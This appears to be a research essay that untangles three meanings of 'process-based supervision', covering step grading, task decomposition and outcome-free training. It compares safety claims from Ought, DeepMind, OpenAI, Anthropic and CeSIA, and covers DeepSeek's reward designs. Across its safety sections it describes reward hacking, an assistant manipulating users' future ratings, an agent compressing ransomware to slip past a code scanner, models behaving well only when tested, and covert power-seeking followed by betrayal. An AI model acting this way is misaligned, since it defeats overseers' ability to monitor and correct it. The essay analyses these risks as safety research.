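The first distinction is between supervised learning, where a model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the most process-based method was purely supervised and the most outcome-based was pure reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can use a PRM's step scores as rewards, and supervised learning can depend heavily on results. Suppose a company collects its chatbot's conversations, keeps those that users rated highly, and trains the chatbot to imitate them. The training program could be identical to one that imitates solutions written by teachers. You could tell that results are shaping the model only from how the company chose the examples. Uesato and colleagues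 point out more generally that the data-gathering procedure matters and that the code often won't fully describe it.

Researchers also distinguish strong supervision, which often means labels for intermediate steps, from weak supervision, which gives less detail. Human judgements of each line and Math-Shepherd's success rates are both strong in this sense, but only the human judgements assess the reasoning itself. A teacher who reads a whole proof and gives it one mark for soundness also assesses the reasoning, but provides little detail.

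The third distinction is whether the model writes out its reasoning. In the DeepMind experiments, models did this under every method, including those that trained only on final answers. Written reasoning makes it practical to grade steps, but the steps may still go ungraded, and the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues make an exception to this last point for strictly modular systems, where separate parts of the system carry out the written steps, so the steps account for more of the reasoning.

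### How strict can "no outcomes" be?

Since results shape every neural network to some extent, as Ought acknowledged, a workable rule has to specify which results it excludes.

Farquhar and colleagues exclude direct observation of what the agent's own action led to from the overseer's judgment of that action. An overseer who has watched many patients take iron supplements may use that experience to judge the assistant's next recommendation, but may not wait to see how this patient responds before setting the mark. The boundary becomes less clear if the overseer keeps changing their standards after seeing how the assistant's earlier advice turned out. Each mark still comes before the result of the advice it judges, but earlier results gradually influence later marks.

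Results can also influence a model through the developers' choices. Uesato and colleagues ran up to five rounds of training for each reinforcement learning method and reported the version with the lowest final-answer error. They did this even for the method that trained on PRM scores and never used final answers as a reward.

This influence is much greater when developers redesign a system repeatedly. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought improved pipelines for answering questions about scientific papers. The developers ran a simple pipeline on questions they knew the correct answers to and looked for mistakes. They then read the record of each step to find the component at fault, changed it, and ran the pipeline again. The paper calls this process supervision, meaning that a developer checks individual steps to improve the program. The developer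 always has the correct answer available while doing so.

One task was to determine whether a clinical trial used a placebo. The original pipeline was right for 71% of 48 test papers. It read only the paragraph that seemed most relevant, and in every trial it got wrong, it had missed the clearest statement that there was a placebo. The developers added two methods based on how they read papers. One identified the groups in the trial and checked whether any received a placebo. The other extracted what each paragraph said about a placebo and combined the results. Accuracy rose to 98%, almost entirely because of the second method.

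In another task, the pipeline had to report how many participants had stuck to their treatment. The developers tried adding a stage that reread all the selected paragraphs together and dropped the unnecessary ones. The stage was sensible, but accuracy was 54% with it and 61% without it. The best version, which left it out, reached 70%. People understood every stage of these pipelines, but the developers chose which stages to keep partly by how often the answers were correct.

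Ought's 2022 post lists neural architecture search as a form of outcome supervision. In this method, a program tries out network designs and keeps those that perform best on test data. Developers who try out designs by hand and keep the best do something similar, but more slowly. The main difference is that the developers can read the record of a failure and insist on a reason for each change, while the program selects on score alone.

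These routes can carry very different amounts of information about results. A choice among five versions of a model carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. DeepMind's training on final answers generated 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems in every round, and the resulting 683,328 right-or-wrong verdicts could carry up to one bit each. Many of the verdicts would be redundant, but together they would still carry far more than 2.3 bits. A model can learn a detailed strategy for exploiting a test from hundreds of thousands of verdicts, but not from one choice among five.

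A single choice can still matter if the options differ in an important way. If two of five versions flatter their users, and the company releases the one with the highest satisfaction score, that choice alone may be enough to release a model that flatters. Such choices also accumulate as a company develops one model after another.

Companies test a model before release, change its training if they dislike the results, and test again. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), a post on how training and testing shape an AI's motives, argues that earlier discussions paid too little attention to this process. The tests are a second source of selection alongside the reward. They can remove bad habits that the reward encouraged, but they can also favour a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

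The post describes process-based supervision as training in which "selection isn't caused by outcomes". Taken literally, this would prevent a company from withdrawing a model for causing harm. It makes more sense to exclude outcomes from the training signal and report separately how they influenced the choice of data, graders and final version. DeepMind's step-by-step PRM training comes close to meeting this standard, and Ought's placebo pipeline meets it if its developers report how they used correct answers.

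### One spectrum or several

Ought and Uesato et al. both place methods on a single spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. This works well when methods differ in only one respect. In Uesato et al.'s experiments at DeepMind, every system was one large network that wrote its reasoning in the same format, so the main difference was the feedback. Training on final answers alone was at one end of the spectrum, and imitating human reasoning was at the other. A model that was trained first by imitation and then on final answers fell between them. Of its correct answers, 12.1% had faulty reasoning, though the difference from pure imitation was not statistically significant.

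A spectrum can also describe mixtures, such as a reward based 90% on step marks and 10% on the final answer. Ought used the spectrum this way, writing that the world would probably be in good shape if, around the time AI transforms society, most systems were largely process-based with small amounts of outcome-based optimization.

The spectrum doesn't work for a method that is process-based in one respect and outcome-based in another. STaR, for example, has a model write out its reasoning, then trains it to imitate the reasoning that led to right answers. Uesato and colleagues used STaR as the most outcome-based method in their comparison. Two months later, Reppert and colleagues included it in a table of prior work on process supervision, which they defined as relying on human-understandable intermediate steps. Each description is accurate in its own sense, since STaR trains on final answers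 and produces readable steps. Reppert and colleagues acknowledged that "process" and "supervision" had different meanings across the work in their table.

Some definitions combine requirements that a training method can meet separately. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes outcome-based oversight as training a model end to end with a signal only for its final output, and says process-based oversight currently relies on human-understandable task decompositions and direct supervision of intermediate steps. A single network that humans grade on every line it writes fits neither description, because its training signal covers much more than the final output but it has no understandable components.

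Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate scales for how far credit passes back and how much approval depends on results. The far end of either scale recreates the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning, so a cautious setting on one can't make up for an extreme setting on the other.

Training an agent to look further ahead can lower its score. In a three-step task in the MONA paper, an agent trained on only its immediate reward happens to take the best path and scores 91. An agent trained to look two steps ahead chooses a path with a higher reward at the second step and scores −91.

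## Which safety arguments were made for one meaning and credited to another?

A safety argument for process-based supervision holds only under the meaning of the term that it assumes. Since 2022, supporters have claimed five main benefits for process-based supervision, but it doesn't provide all five under any one of the three meanings.

| Claimed benefit | Step grading | Human-understandable decomposition | Outcome-free training |
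|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that people endorse | Yes, for the reasoning they can read | Yes, down to the level of components | No, people approve only the proposed action |
| No incentive to tamper with later feedback | No | Only if nobody trains components on later results | Yes |
| Works where nobody can measure outcomes | Yes, unless the grades come from known answers | Yes, if the task splits into parts people can judge | Yes, if overseers can judge actions in advance |
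| Less hidden computation | No | Yes, if the components are small | No |
| Little or no loss of performance | Yes, for choosing among maths solutions | Its advocates expected a loss | Its advocates expected a loss |

### Reasoning that people endorse

A central part of OpenAI's 2023 safety case was that process supervision rewards a model for following "an aligned chain-of-thought" and makes interpretable reasoning more likely. Step grading can support a modest version of this claim. If people grade every line and trainers reward the good ones, the model should write more lines that people accept.

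But the word "aligned" covers more than the annotators judged. They decided whether each step of a maths solution was correct and reasonable. They did not assess whether the model was pursuing the right aim, and that question rarely comes up in algebra.

CeSIA's *Process Oversight*, part of its AI safety textbook, lists conditions that written reasoning must meet before overseers can rely on it. The reasoning has to produce the conclusion rather than justify it afterwards, include every critical step, and contain no hidden messages. Marking lines for correctness doesn't establish any of this. A model could settle on an answer and then write a derivation in which every line is correct. Decomposition does more to meet the first condition, because a component that receives only the previous component's output can't work from anything else in the task.

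CeSIA also describes a danger that remains even if the written reasoning is honest and complete. People who drive a species to extinction seldom plan to; they clear a forest or build on it without thinking about the species. An AI could cause large-scale harm in the same way, and a grader would find no bad step in its reasoning. The overseer would have to foresee the harm unaided. Outcome-free training at least requires overseers to consider an action's likely effects, but it doesn't help them predict those effects.

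### No incentive to tamper with the feedback

Uesato and colleagues titled one section of their maths paper "Process-based approaches avoid tampering incentives". Their example is an assistant that could make its users easier to please. If users rate its individual actions rather than their overall satisfaction, the assistant can still change what they will want later, but that change doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it. Training therefore gives the assistant no incentive to make the change.

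The title refers to process-based approaches in general, but the argument depends on outcome-free training. Suppose users rate each action separately and the trainers add up the ratings, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. If the assistant nudges users on Monday and they are easier to please on Tuesday, Tuesday's higher ratings reinforce Monday's nudge, even though each action got its own rating.

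Uesato and colleagues say in a footnote that the contrast between process and outcome applies to any sequence of actions, and that the only actions in their maths problems are reasoning steps. In maths, grading the reasoning is therefore the same job as rating the actions, which helps to explain how one name came to cover both ideas. The two jobs differ for an assistant that sends emails, where one overseer might read its reasoning while another judges only the email.

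Farquhar and colleagues object to crediting step grades with this benefit. Their appendix on existing remedies for reward hacking includes process supervision, citing the DeepMind and OpenAI maths papers. They argue that if trainers still pass credit backward, the agent learns to follow a process that looks good and also earns a high final reward, so it can still learn harmful strategies that nobody detects. Their experiments support this, since ordinary reinforcement learning led to reward hacking with the same step grades that MONA used.

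However, this criticism doesn't fit either maths paper well. The problem in the MONA experiments came from training a model on the total of its step grades, and neither group did that. DeepMind treated each step as a separate episode when it trained with a PRM, and OpenAI didn't train the model that wrote the solutions. A reader of the appendix could wrongly conclude that DeepMind's method has this flaw.

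Ought made a similar claim in 2022, writing that if developers don't need to look at outcomes, "We don't run the risk of our outcome measures being gamed". This claim is about outcome-free training, and it is nearly true by definition. But when Ought explained how to avoid gaming, it described decomposition, in which people understand each component's role and have reasons to expect the component to fulfil it.

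The incentive to game a measure disappears only if nobody trains the component on that measure, however well we understand the component's role. Ought's description of its approach as "safety by construction" is too strong even then, because a component that learns from human ratings can learn to impress the raters.

### Tasks without measurable outcomes

In a separate post on its strategy, Ought said it chose to build Elicit out of parts based on human reasoning because it wanted AI to help with questions where useful results may take decades to arrive, such as the long-term effects of vaccines.

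The three meanings come closest to sharing one benefit, which is that people can oversee a long task without waiting for its final outcome. People can grade a step without knowing how the whole project turned out, and an overseer can approve an action in advance. Decomposition makes both jobs easier by turning a long task into short ones. Ought stated this conditionally because it regarded reliably splitting up long tasks as an unsolved problem.

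Step grades computed from known answers are the exception. Math-Shepherd labels a step by checking whether continuations from it reach the right answer, so it couldn't label the steps of a 30-year forecast until the outcome was known.

The main experiments on step grading also used problems with known answers, where this benefit isn't needed. OpenAI said it was unknown how broadly its results would generalise. CeSIA cites the maths results and suggests that process-based supervision might "similarly" help with long-term planning and decision making. This is a large extrapolation, because OpenAI measured success by checking final answers, and nobody can check a long-term plan that way when it is made.

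Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) treat the same question as open in *FindTheFlaws*. They assembled five datasets of sound and flawed solutions, covering medicine, maths, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts checked the solutions or marked the errors. One use they propose is testing whether models trained on OpenAI's maths labels can also find mistakes in other subjects.

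### Less hidden computation

Only decomposition offers this benefit. Ought presented decomposition as a complement to interpretability research, in which researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity. Ought wrote, "The better we are at decomposition, the less weight rests on these alternatives."

Steven Byrnes at first thought Karnofsky's proposal must offer this benefit too. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he attributes that impression partly to Ought's post, which Karnofsky had cited. He and Karnofsky exchanged 7,000 words before Byrnes learned that Karnofsky would accept hours of thinking that nobody could read.

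The misunderstanding matters because the two versions protect against different dangers. Karnofsky offered his version only as a way to avoid accidentally rewarding an AI for dangerous behaviour, not as a complete solution to AI safety. Byrnes describes an AI that occasionally seeks a little power, such as money or influence, during training without anyone noticing. This helps it do its task better, so training reinforces the behaviour and the AI gradually becomes bolder. Byrnes agrees that Karnofsky's version would prevent this.

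Karnofsky contrasts it with an AI that never seeks power during training and then suddenly turns on its overseers. Limiting hidden computation could help prevent such a betrayal, but his version of process-based supervision doesn't limit it. He instead hopes that the goals encouraged by training will make a betrayal less likely. A reader who confused the two versions would wrongly think that his proposal limits hidden computation.

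### The effect on performance

AI safety researchers call the performance lost by using a safer method its alignment tax. OpenAI reported that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain", because its process-supervised reward model picked correct solutions more often than its outcome-supervised one. OpenAI hoped this result would encourage other developers to adopt process supervision.

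The finding applies to step grading, specifically when it is used to choose among finished solutions. It also doesn't account for the human work needed to produce the labels. In DeepMind's experiments, training on final answers used between one and four tokens of human-supplied text per question. Imitating human solutions took hundreds and produced a similar rate of wrong answers. A developer who cared only about right answers would have needed much more human-supplied text for this process-based method and gained little.

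For the other two meanings, even supporters expected worse performance. Ought wrote that developers could "almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single measure. It pointed out that structured systems for vision and language had performed much worse than networks trained end to end.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will get less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning "almost by definition", because it doesn't optimize for total reward. In 2025 they advised against using it for current systems, whose reward hacking developers could still find and fix. But MONA's programming results showed that lower measured reward doesn't always mean worse work.

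Byrnes expects a far greater loss once AI is powerful enough to transform society. He calls the tax "potentially infinite", meaning an AI trained this way might be unable to do anything important. He accepts that the tax may be zero or even negative for today's systems.

One of his reasons concerns how an AI finds things out. Suppose an AI designing a lidar sensor proposes buying a laser safety standard for $225, saying it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. Its overseers can't tell whether it is really unsure, or already knows the answer and has learned that such proposals are rated highly. They can reward purchases that seem likely to resolve somebody's uncertainty, but they can't single out the ones that resolve the AI's own.

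OpenAI's test couldn't reveal a problem like this, because its grader only chose among finished solutions. The negative tax it found therefore tells us very little about how much performance outcome-free training would lose. Byrnes's pessimism is also no argument against using a PRM to check maths.

### How Anthropic combined the meanings

In March 2023, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* presented "process-oriented learning" as one of the company's main research directions. Anthropic compared it to learning from an expert coach. The learner practises the coach's methods, and success during practice may not matter much. Anthropic then listed three benefits that such training would have, "at least on a conceptual level".

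The first argument was that human experts would continue to understand the steps an AI follows, because the processes "will have to be justified to humans". Step grading can require a justification for every visible step. But if the AI does a lot of thinking between those steps, experts may understand the justifications without understanding how it chose what to do. Understanding that choice requires decomposition into small components.

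Anthropic also wrote that AI systems would be "rewarded only based on the efficacy and comprehensibility of their processes", and so wouldn't be rewarded for succeeding in harmful or inscrutable ways. The word "only" suggests that training would ignore outcomes, but "efficacy" is ambiguous. A trainer could judge in advance whether a process is likely to work, or measure how often it does. Measuring success would bring outcomes back into the training signal, much as Math-Shepherd does.

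The remaining benefit was that training shouldn't reward an AI for acquiring resources or deceiving people, because humans or their proxies would give "negative feedback for individual acquisitive processes". This is step grading. It works only if the graders notice the problem, and reliably only if later rewards can't cancel out the penalty. For example, if a grader gives −0.2 to an unnecessary purchase of computing power that raises later marks by 0.5, ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting would credit the purchase with 0.3, so training would favour it.

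Anthropic concluded that training AI systems only in this way "might be the simplest way to ameliorate a host of issues". But a method would provide all three benefits only if it graded steps, kept hidden computation small and excluded outcomes from training. A pipeline of separately trained components could do this, but it would not be simple. Anthropic did say it wanted to study the method's limitations, including the safety problems that might arise from mixing process and outcome training.

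### How later writers passed the claims on

CeSIA's textbook combines several of these sources. Its opening description of learning by trial and error closely follows Anthropic's wording. Its definition, which requires both task decomposition and step supervision, is almost the same as Ought's. Its account of the safety benefits follows OpenAI's, including the idea of a process that humans endorse.

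The textbook says process-based supervision "theoretically mitigates" specification gaming (roughly another name for reward hacking) "to a large extent", and cites OpenAI's maths paper for the reasons. But OpenAI's main experiment used fixed models to write the solutions, so it couldn't show whether step grades reduce reward hacking in a model that learns from them. The system OpenAI tested also didn't meet the first half of the textbook's definition, because one large network wrote each solution.

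CeSIA also compares process supervision to reward shaping, in which trainers add small intermediate rewards to speed up learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent maximizes the sum of these rewards and later ones. A student who followed this comparison could build the same setup that produced reward hacking in the MONA experiments, while believing it reduced the risk.

Recchia and colleagues also treat Anthropic's idea as step grading. They cite Anthropic for research on process-oriented learning that compares rewarding each step with rewarding only the final answer. Anthropic had described a research direction and reported no such comparison. They then present OpenAI's maths experiment as a study of process-oriented learning.

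This matters little for their paper, which is about finding errors in written solutions and needs only the step-grading meaning. They make a more doubtful claim when they write that the success of OpenAI's labels suggests that feedback on the chain of thought can "guide models to more faithful reasoning". If "faithful" means that the text reflects how the model reached its answer, OpenAI's experiment didn't test this.

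### The same confusion in 2025

Byrnes was puzzled again in January 2025, when the MONA paper distinguished its method, which he recognised as Karnofsky's, from process supervision. In a comment on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, he said he hadn't read the two maths papers it cited, but guessed that they might cover both Karnofsky's idea and a hybrid in which later rewards still affected earlier steps. He also guessed that they might be about improving capabilities, while MONA was about safety.

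A co-author replied that this sounded basically right, and that the paper was partly meant to make this distinction and clarify where the safety benefits come from. He had forgotten Byrnes's 2023 post while working on the paper, and came across it again the day after publication.

The exchange cleared up what MONA was, but Byrnes's guess about the maths papers was only partly right. Both groups behind those papers were interested in safety as well as performance, and DeepMind's paper had made a version of MONA's central argument in its section on tampering. Neither group had tested the hybrid Byrnes described, in which human grades for each step feed into ordinary reinforcement learning.

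### How much the confusion matters

The early authors were fairly careful about what they claimed. Uesato and colleagues kept the tampering argument separate from their results and listed it among motivations "yet to be empirically validated". OpenAI didn't claim that step grading prevents tampering, and it limited its claim about performance to maths. Ought said that reducing hidden computation would help only "on the margin".

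Supporters of all three ideas also want to avoid training AI to achieve impressive results by means that nobody understands. Ought and Uesato et al. both described a spectrum, so they never suggested that every process-based method would be equally safe. But readers can easily assume that a method partway along a single spectrum has some of every benefit. Combining step grades with ordinary reinforcement learning looks more process-based than training on final answers alone, but the incentive to tamper with later feedback remains.

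Much of the confusion therefore came from loose wording, which did little harm where the writer needed only one meaning, as in *FindTheFlaws*. It was more serious in Anthropic's list and CeSIA's textbook, where readers could expect one method to provide benefits that depend on several.

The most dangerous mistake is to expect step grading to remove the incentive to tamper, because developers who believe this might make bad behaviour harder to see. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money on a computer and discovers ransomware, malicious software used for extortion. Its overseers didn't anticipate this, but they scan all outgoing code and catch it. If they then use the scanner's results as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

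An agent trained with MONA would have no reason to learn this trick, because compressing the code wouldn't make its action look more useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Developers who can't rule out later rewards affecting earlier steps may do better to use such a monitor only to watch for problems, not for training.

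## Did AI developers adopt process-based supervision?

The answer differs for each meaning, and for some well-known models only the developer could say. Some developers have trained models on judgements of how they reached their answers, although DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave up grading individual steps while developing its best-known model. The published accounts of the leading reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 describe single large networks rather than assemblies of parts that people understand. As for outcome-free training, its inventors advised against using it on the systems of early 2025.

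### Ought's forecast

In April 2022, Ought thought it was "up in the air" whether the most powerful systems would be mainly process-based or outcome-based. It described a race between the two, with process-based systems ahead. Most software at the time used little machine learning, and used it for small jobs with an obvious purpose, such as ranking search results. The process-based systems in the lead were therefore ordinary software with some machine learning in it.

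Ought expected AI developers to be pushed towards outcome-based supervision. It thought DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and that their researchers preferred outcome-based methods even where these worked worse.

Ought hoped that process-based systems might learn to protect themselves. One component would propose changes to the system, with reasons, and another would check them. The checker would reject any change whose only merit was raising the overall score, because it would blur what some component was for. Ought conceded that this defence works only inside one system, and only if there is a fairly clear line between components with a role and components without one. It would not stop a competitor from tuning everything at once, and at least one reader of the post didn't accept the argument.

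Ought also named two things that could favour process-based systems. One was impressive results from process-based feedback, which might change researchers' habits, and the other was laws similar to existing rules on algorithmic transparency. OpenAI's 2023 maths results resembled the first, but they were results for step grading, while the race Ought described was mostly about how systems are built.

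### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first of the reasoning models, in September 2024. These models write a long chain of thought before they answer. In the launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck.

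The post does not say what earned a reward. Its description fits rewards for correct final answers, for good marks from a step grader, or for some mixture of the two. This matters because only 16 months earlier OpenAI had presented step grading as a way to train models, and o1 was the obvious place to use it.

OpenAI did disclose that it used a grader of some kind to choose among finished answers. On AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, o1 got 74% of the questions right with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and ranking 1,000 answers with "a learned scoring function" raised it to 93%. A version of o1 trained further on programming used a similar function, along with test cases, to choose which 50 programs to submit for each problem in an informatics olympiad. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submissions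 picked at random.

OpenAI didn't say what the scoring function was trained on. It may have been developed from OpenAI's 2023 process reward model (PRM), which also picked the best of many solutions, but it could equally have been an outcome reward model (ORM).

The post contains two statements about the chain of thought that are hard to reconcile. OpenAI reports good results from integrating its rules for model behaviour into the chain of thought, so that the model reasons about them. But it also explains that it wants to monitor the chain of thought for signs of trouble, and that "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". OpenAI may have taught the model to think about the rules without rewarding it for thoughts that complied with them, but this isn't clear from the post. The second statement also doesn't rule out rewarding correct reasoning steps.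 A grader that checked only whether each line of algebra was valid would be consistent with the statement's wording, though not with OpenAI's wish to leave the model's thoughts unaltered.

The best public evidence about the missing reward is indirect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on monitoring, describes how developers train reasoning models and cites o1 as one example. According to the paper, training doesn't directly supervise the chain of thought, and shapes it only through its contribution to a highly rewarded final answer. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, including Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, so the description probably fits o1. But the description is general, its authors wrote in a personal capacity, and it doesn't fit every model they cite.

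### DeepSeek-R1

One of those models was DeepSeek-R1, whose developers published far more about its rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1 and a forerunner, R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. A program compared R1-Zero's final answers to maths problems with the known answers, and ran its solutions to programming problems on test cases. The model also earned an equally weighted reward for placing its reasoning between the required markers. No part of the reward measured whether the reasoning was sound.

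R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, and training compared them with one another. The credit for an attempt was

(its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of the 16 attempts reach the right answer and all 16 use the markers properly. Each successful attempt then gets about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58, and that number applies to the whole attempt. If a successful attempt contained a nonsensical line, as the face-mask solution in DeepMind's experiment did, training would reinforce that line along with the rest. The method was still very effective. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

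Early in the project, DeepSeek had also tried PRMs, which it lists among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a PRM that is itself a trained model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the rest of the training process.

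The first reason is strong for models of this kind. Primary-school maths solutions are set out line by line, but R1-Zero wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens, often revising earlier steps and trying other approaches. DeepMind's 2022 labelling rule counts every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, so a model that corrected its own mistake would get no credit for doing so. The rule would have to change before it could reward the self-correction that made these models useful. The second reason is consistent with what Xie and colleagues later found about automatic labels for competition problems.

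The third reason is a weaker argument against judging the process than it seems. DeepSeek says "inevitably" but gives no figures for its failed attempt. More importantly, it raised the same objection to outcome reward models, and it kept trained reward models of both kinds away from reasoning tasks. It preferred programmed checks to trained judges, and maths and code had a reliable check for final answers but no comparable one for steps.

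DeepSeek added that its failures didn't prove that the approach can't produce good reasoning models. It found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which is close to what OpenAI had tested in 2023. But it didn't find them worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

The other failure DeepSeek listed was Monte Carlo tree search, in which the model split its answers into parts and a second model estimated how promising each partial answer was. DeepSeek found the second model difficult to train well, and there were far more possible continuations than in chess. Under the broad definition, which counts any step score as process supervision, DeepSeek gave up two forms of it.

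R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of more conversational reasoning, then returned to reinforcement learning and added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. This reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the text more readable.

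Late in training, DeepSeek added reward models for general requests. It applied the helpfulness model only to the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but applied the safety model to the whole response, including the reasoning. It had trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

DeepSeek therefore rewarded R1 for the language and safety of its reasoning, while relying on the check of the final answer to judge whether that reasoning was sound. This supervised the chain of thought directly, but without the step grading that OpenAI had described.

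Others followed R1's example. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called it "quite influential". Ought had suggested that impressive results could change researchers' tastes, and R1 was an impressive result for outcome-based supervision.

### Grading whole proofs

Later in 2025, DeepSeek did train a model on judgements of its mathematical working. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to address two shortcomings of rewarding final answers. A model can reach the right answer through bad logic, and a request to prove a theorem often has no final answer to check.

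The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that required proofs and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a broadly sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. They used these scores to train a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's, provided it followed the required format.

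This left a loophole, because the verifier could still receive the full reward for correctly giving a bad proof 0 even if the flaws it listed did not exist. This was the face-mask problem again, now in the verifier, with a right verdict resting on wrong reasons. The researchers again responded by judging the reasoning. Experts rated the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained another model to imitate those ratings, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the rating its analysis received. The average rating, as measured by that same model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

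The researchers then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. Along with each proof, this model writes an assessment of its own work, and its reward is

0.76 × score for the proof + 0.24 × score for the self-assessment

Suppose a proof has a small gap and earns 0.5. If the model's self-assessment describes the gap accurately, the total reward is 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If the self-assessment rates the proof as perfect, it can score at most 0.5, so the total is at most 0.50. Reporting the gap therefore earns more than hiding it, and repairing it earns more still, since a perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

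As the writer improved, its remaining errors became harder to spot, and the researchers retrained the verifier on them. Experts helped label the new proofs at first, but models did all the labelling in the last two rounds. The verifier examined each proof many times, other checks tested whether the problems it reported were real, and a proof passed only if none were. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

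Experts also marked the finished model's best proofs, which it had produced with a great deal of computation. They found it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

This method avoids most of DeepSeek's objections to PRMs. The verifier scores a whole proof, so nobody has to define a step. Models take over the labelling when there is too much for people to do. DeepSeek had counted retraining the reward model as a drawback in the R1 project, but here retraining the verifier is routine.

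Whether this method counts as process-based supervision depends on the definition. The verifier judges the working without a reference answer, but it gives one mark per proof, so a definition that requires a separate mark for each step would exclude the method. The proof-writing stage also comes close to outcome-free training, because the reward doesn't depend on any observed result or on how later tasks turn out. The method doesn't make the model's internal workings easier to understand.

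Other researchers have used rubrics, which are lists of marking criteria, for a similar purpose. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2025) found that many solutions reached the right answer through unsound reasoning. Some jumped to a correct result without a valid derivation, which the researchers linked to shortcuts such as recalling a memorised answer. Under a rubric, such a solution can lose marks that it would keep if only the final answer were checked.

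Research papers often describe rewards for the separate steps of an agent's work, but some of these rewards, like DeltaTTG's, only divide credit for the final result among the steps. A company could use such a method and truthfully report using process rewards, even though every reward was based on the final result. These papers are also poor evidence of what the largest developers do, because they show only that the methods exist.

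### Understandable parts and outcome-free training

DeepSeek's reasons for the design of R1-Zero contradict Ought's. Ought wanted to build systems out of tasks that people could demonstrate. DeepSeek argued that models which copy human thought processes can't do better than their human examples. It wanted to leave room for "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways", so it skipped the imitation stage that usually comes before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek brought back some human-style examples for R1, mainly to make the reasoning readable.

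Reasoning models, as Korbak and colleagues describe them, are just as far from Ought's idea. They compare the chain of thought to a network's internal activations, because training adjusts both towards whatever leads to a rewarded answer. Ought had criticised MuZero for this kind of training. Unlike MuZero, a language model starts with a strong tendency to use words as people do, so its chain of thought usually remains readable.

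Elicit remains the clearest case of a developer that set out to break tasks into steps that humans can understand, although it now relies on outcome-trained models from other companies.

Developers have mostly chosen not to use outcome-free training. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025, "we do not recommend that today's systems be trained with MONA". They reasoned that those systems could do only limited harm, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for any safety property so important that a developer could not tolerate even rare, disguised failures.

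A reader of the blog post about MONA asked why companies hadn't already used the method if it worked. A co-author replied that he worked for one of those companies and wouldn't speculate in public. He did say that he could suggest improvements at any leading laboratory, so the method's absence didn't prove that it wouldn't help. But he also thought there was little serious reward hacking at the time, "and so you probably don't want to use MONA". That judgement was about the models of early 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

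The team behind the paper then moved on to other work. In March 2026, Heath still listed trials in areas with real risks, such as medical treatment, as a next step.

A program that compares a maths answer with an answer key is not measuring an outcome in Karnofsky's sense, because nobody has yet acted on the answer. R1-Zero's maths training therefore breaks none of his rules. A critic could call R1 the standard example of outcome-based training, while a follower of Karnofsky could describe the same maths reward as process-based.

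The dispute matters in practice when developers train agents that take many actions and get responses from the outside world between them. Farquhar and colleagues observed that this multi-step training was already increasing. An agent that sends an email on Monday and earns a reward on Friday is learning from consequences in Karnofsky's sense too.

### Verdicts on the industry

Most published verdicts on the fate of process supervision are about step grading, whether or not their authors say so.

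*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that R1 "uses only outcome-based rewards", which it lists as accuracy and format. This describes R1-Zero well, although it is odd to call a format reward outcome-based. It omits the language and safety rewards that DeepSeek applied to R1's reasoning. The guide also gives reasons for the absence of a PRM that differ from DeepSeek's. For example, it says that rewarding each step would have stopped the model from learning to correct itself. DeepSeek did suspect that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration, but gave this as its reason for skipping imitation.

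*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) says DeepSeek "dropped" process reward models. This is accurate for R1's reinforcement learning, and the paper places the attempt in the early stages of the project. It is not true of DeepSeek's work as a whole, as DeepSeekMath-V2 shows.

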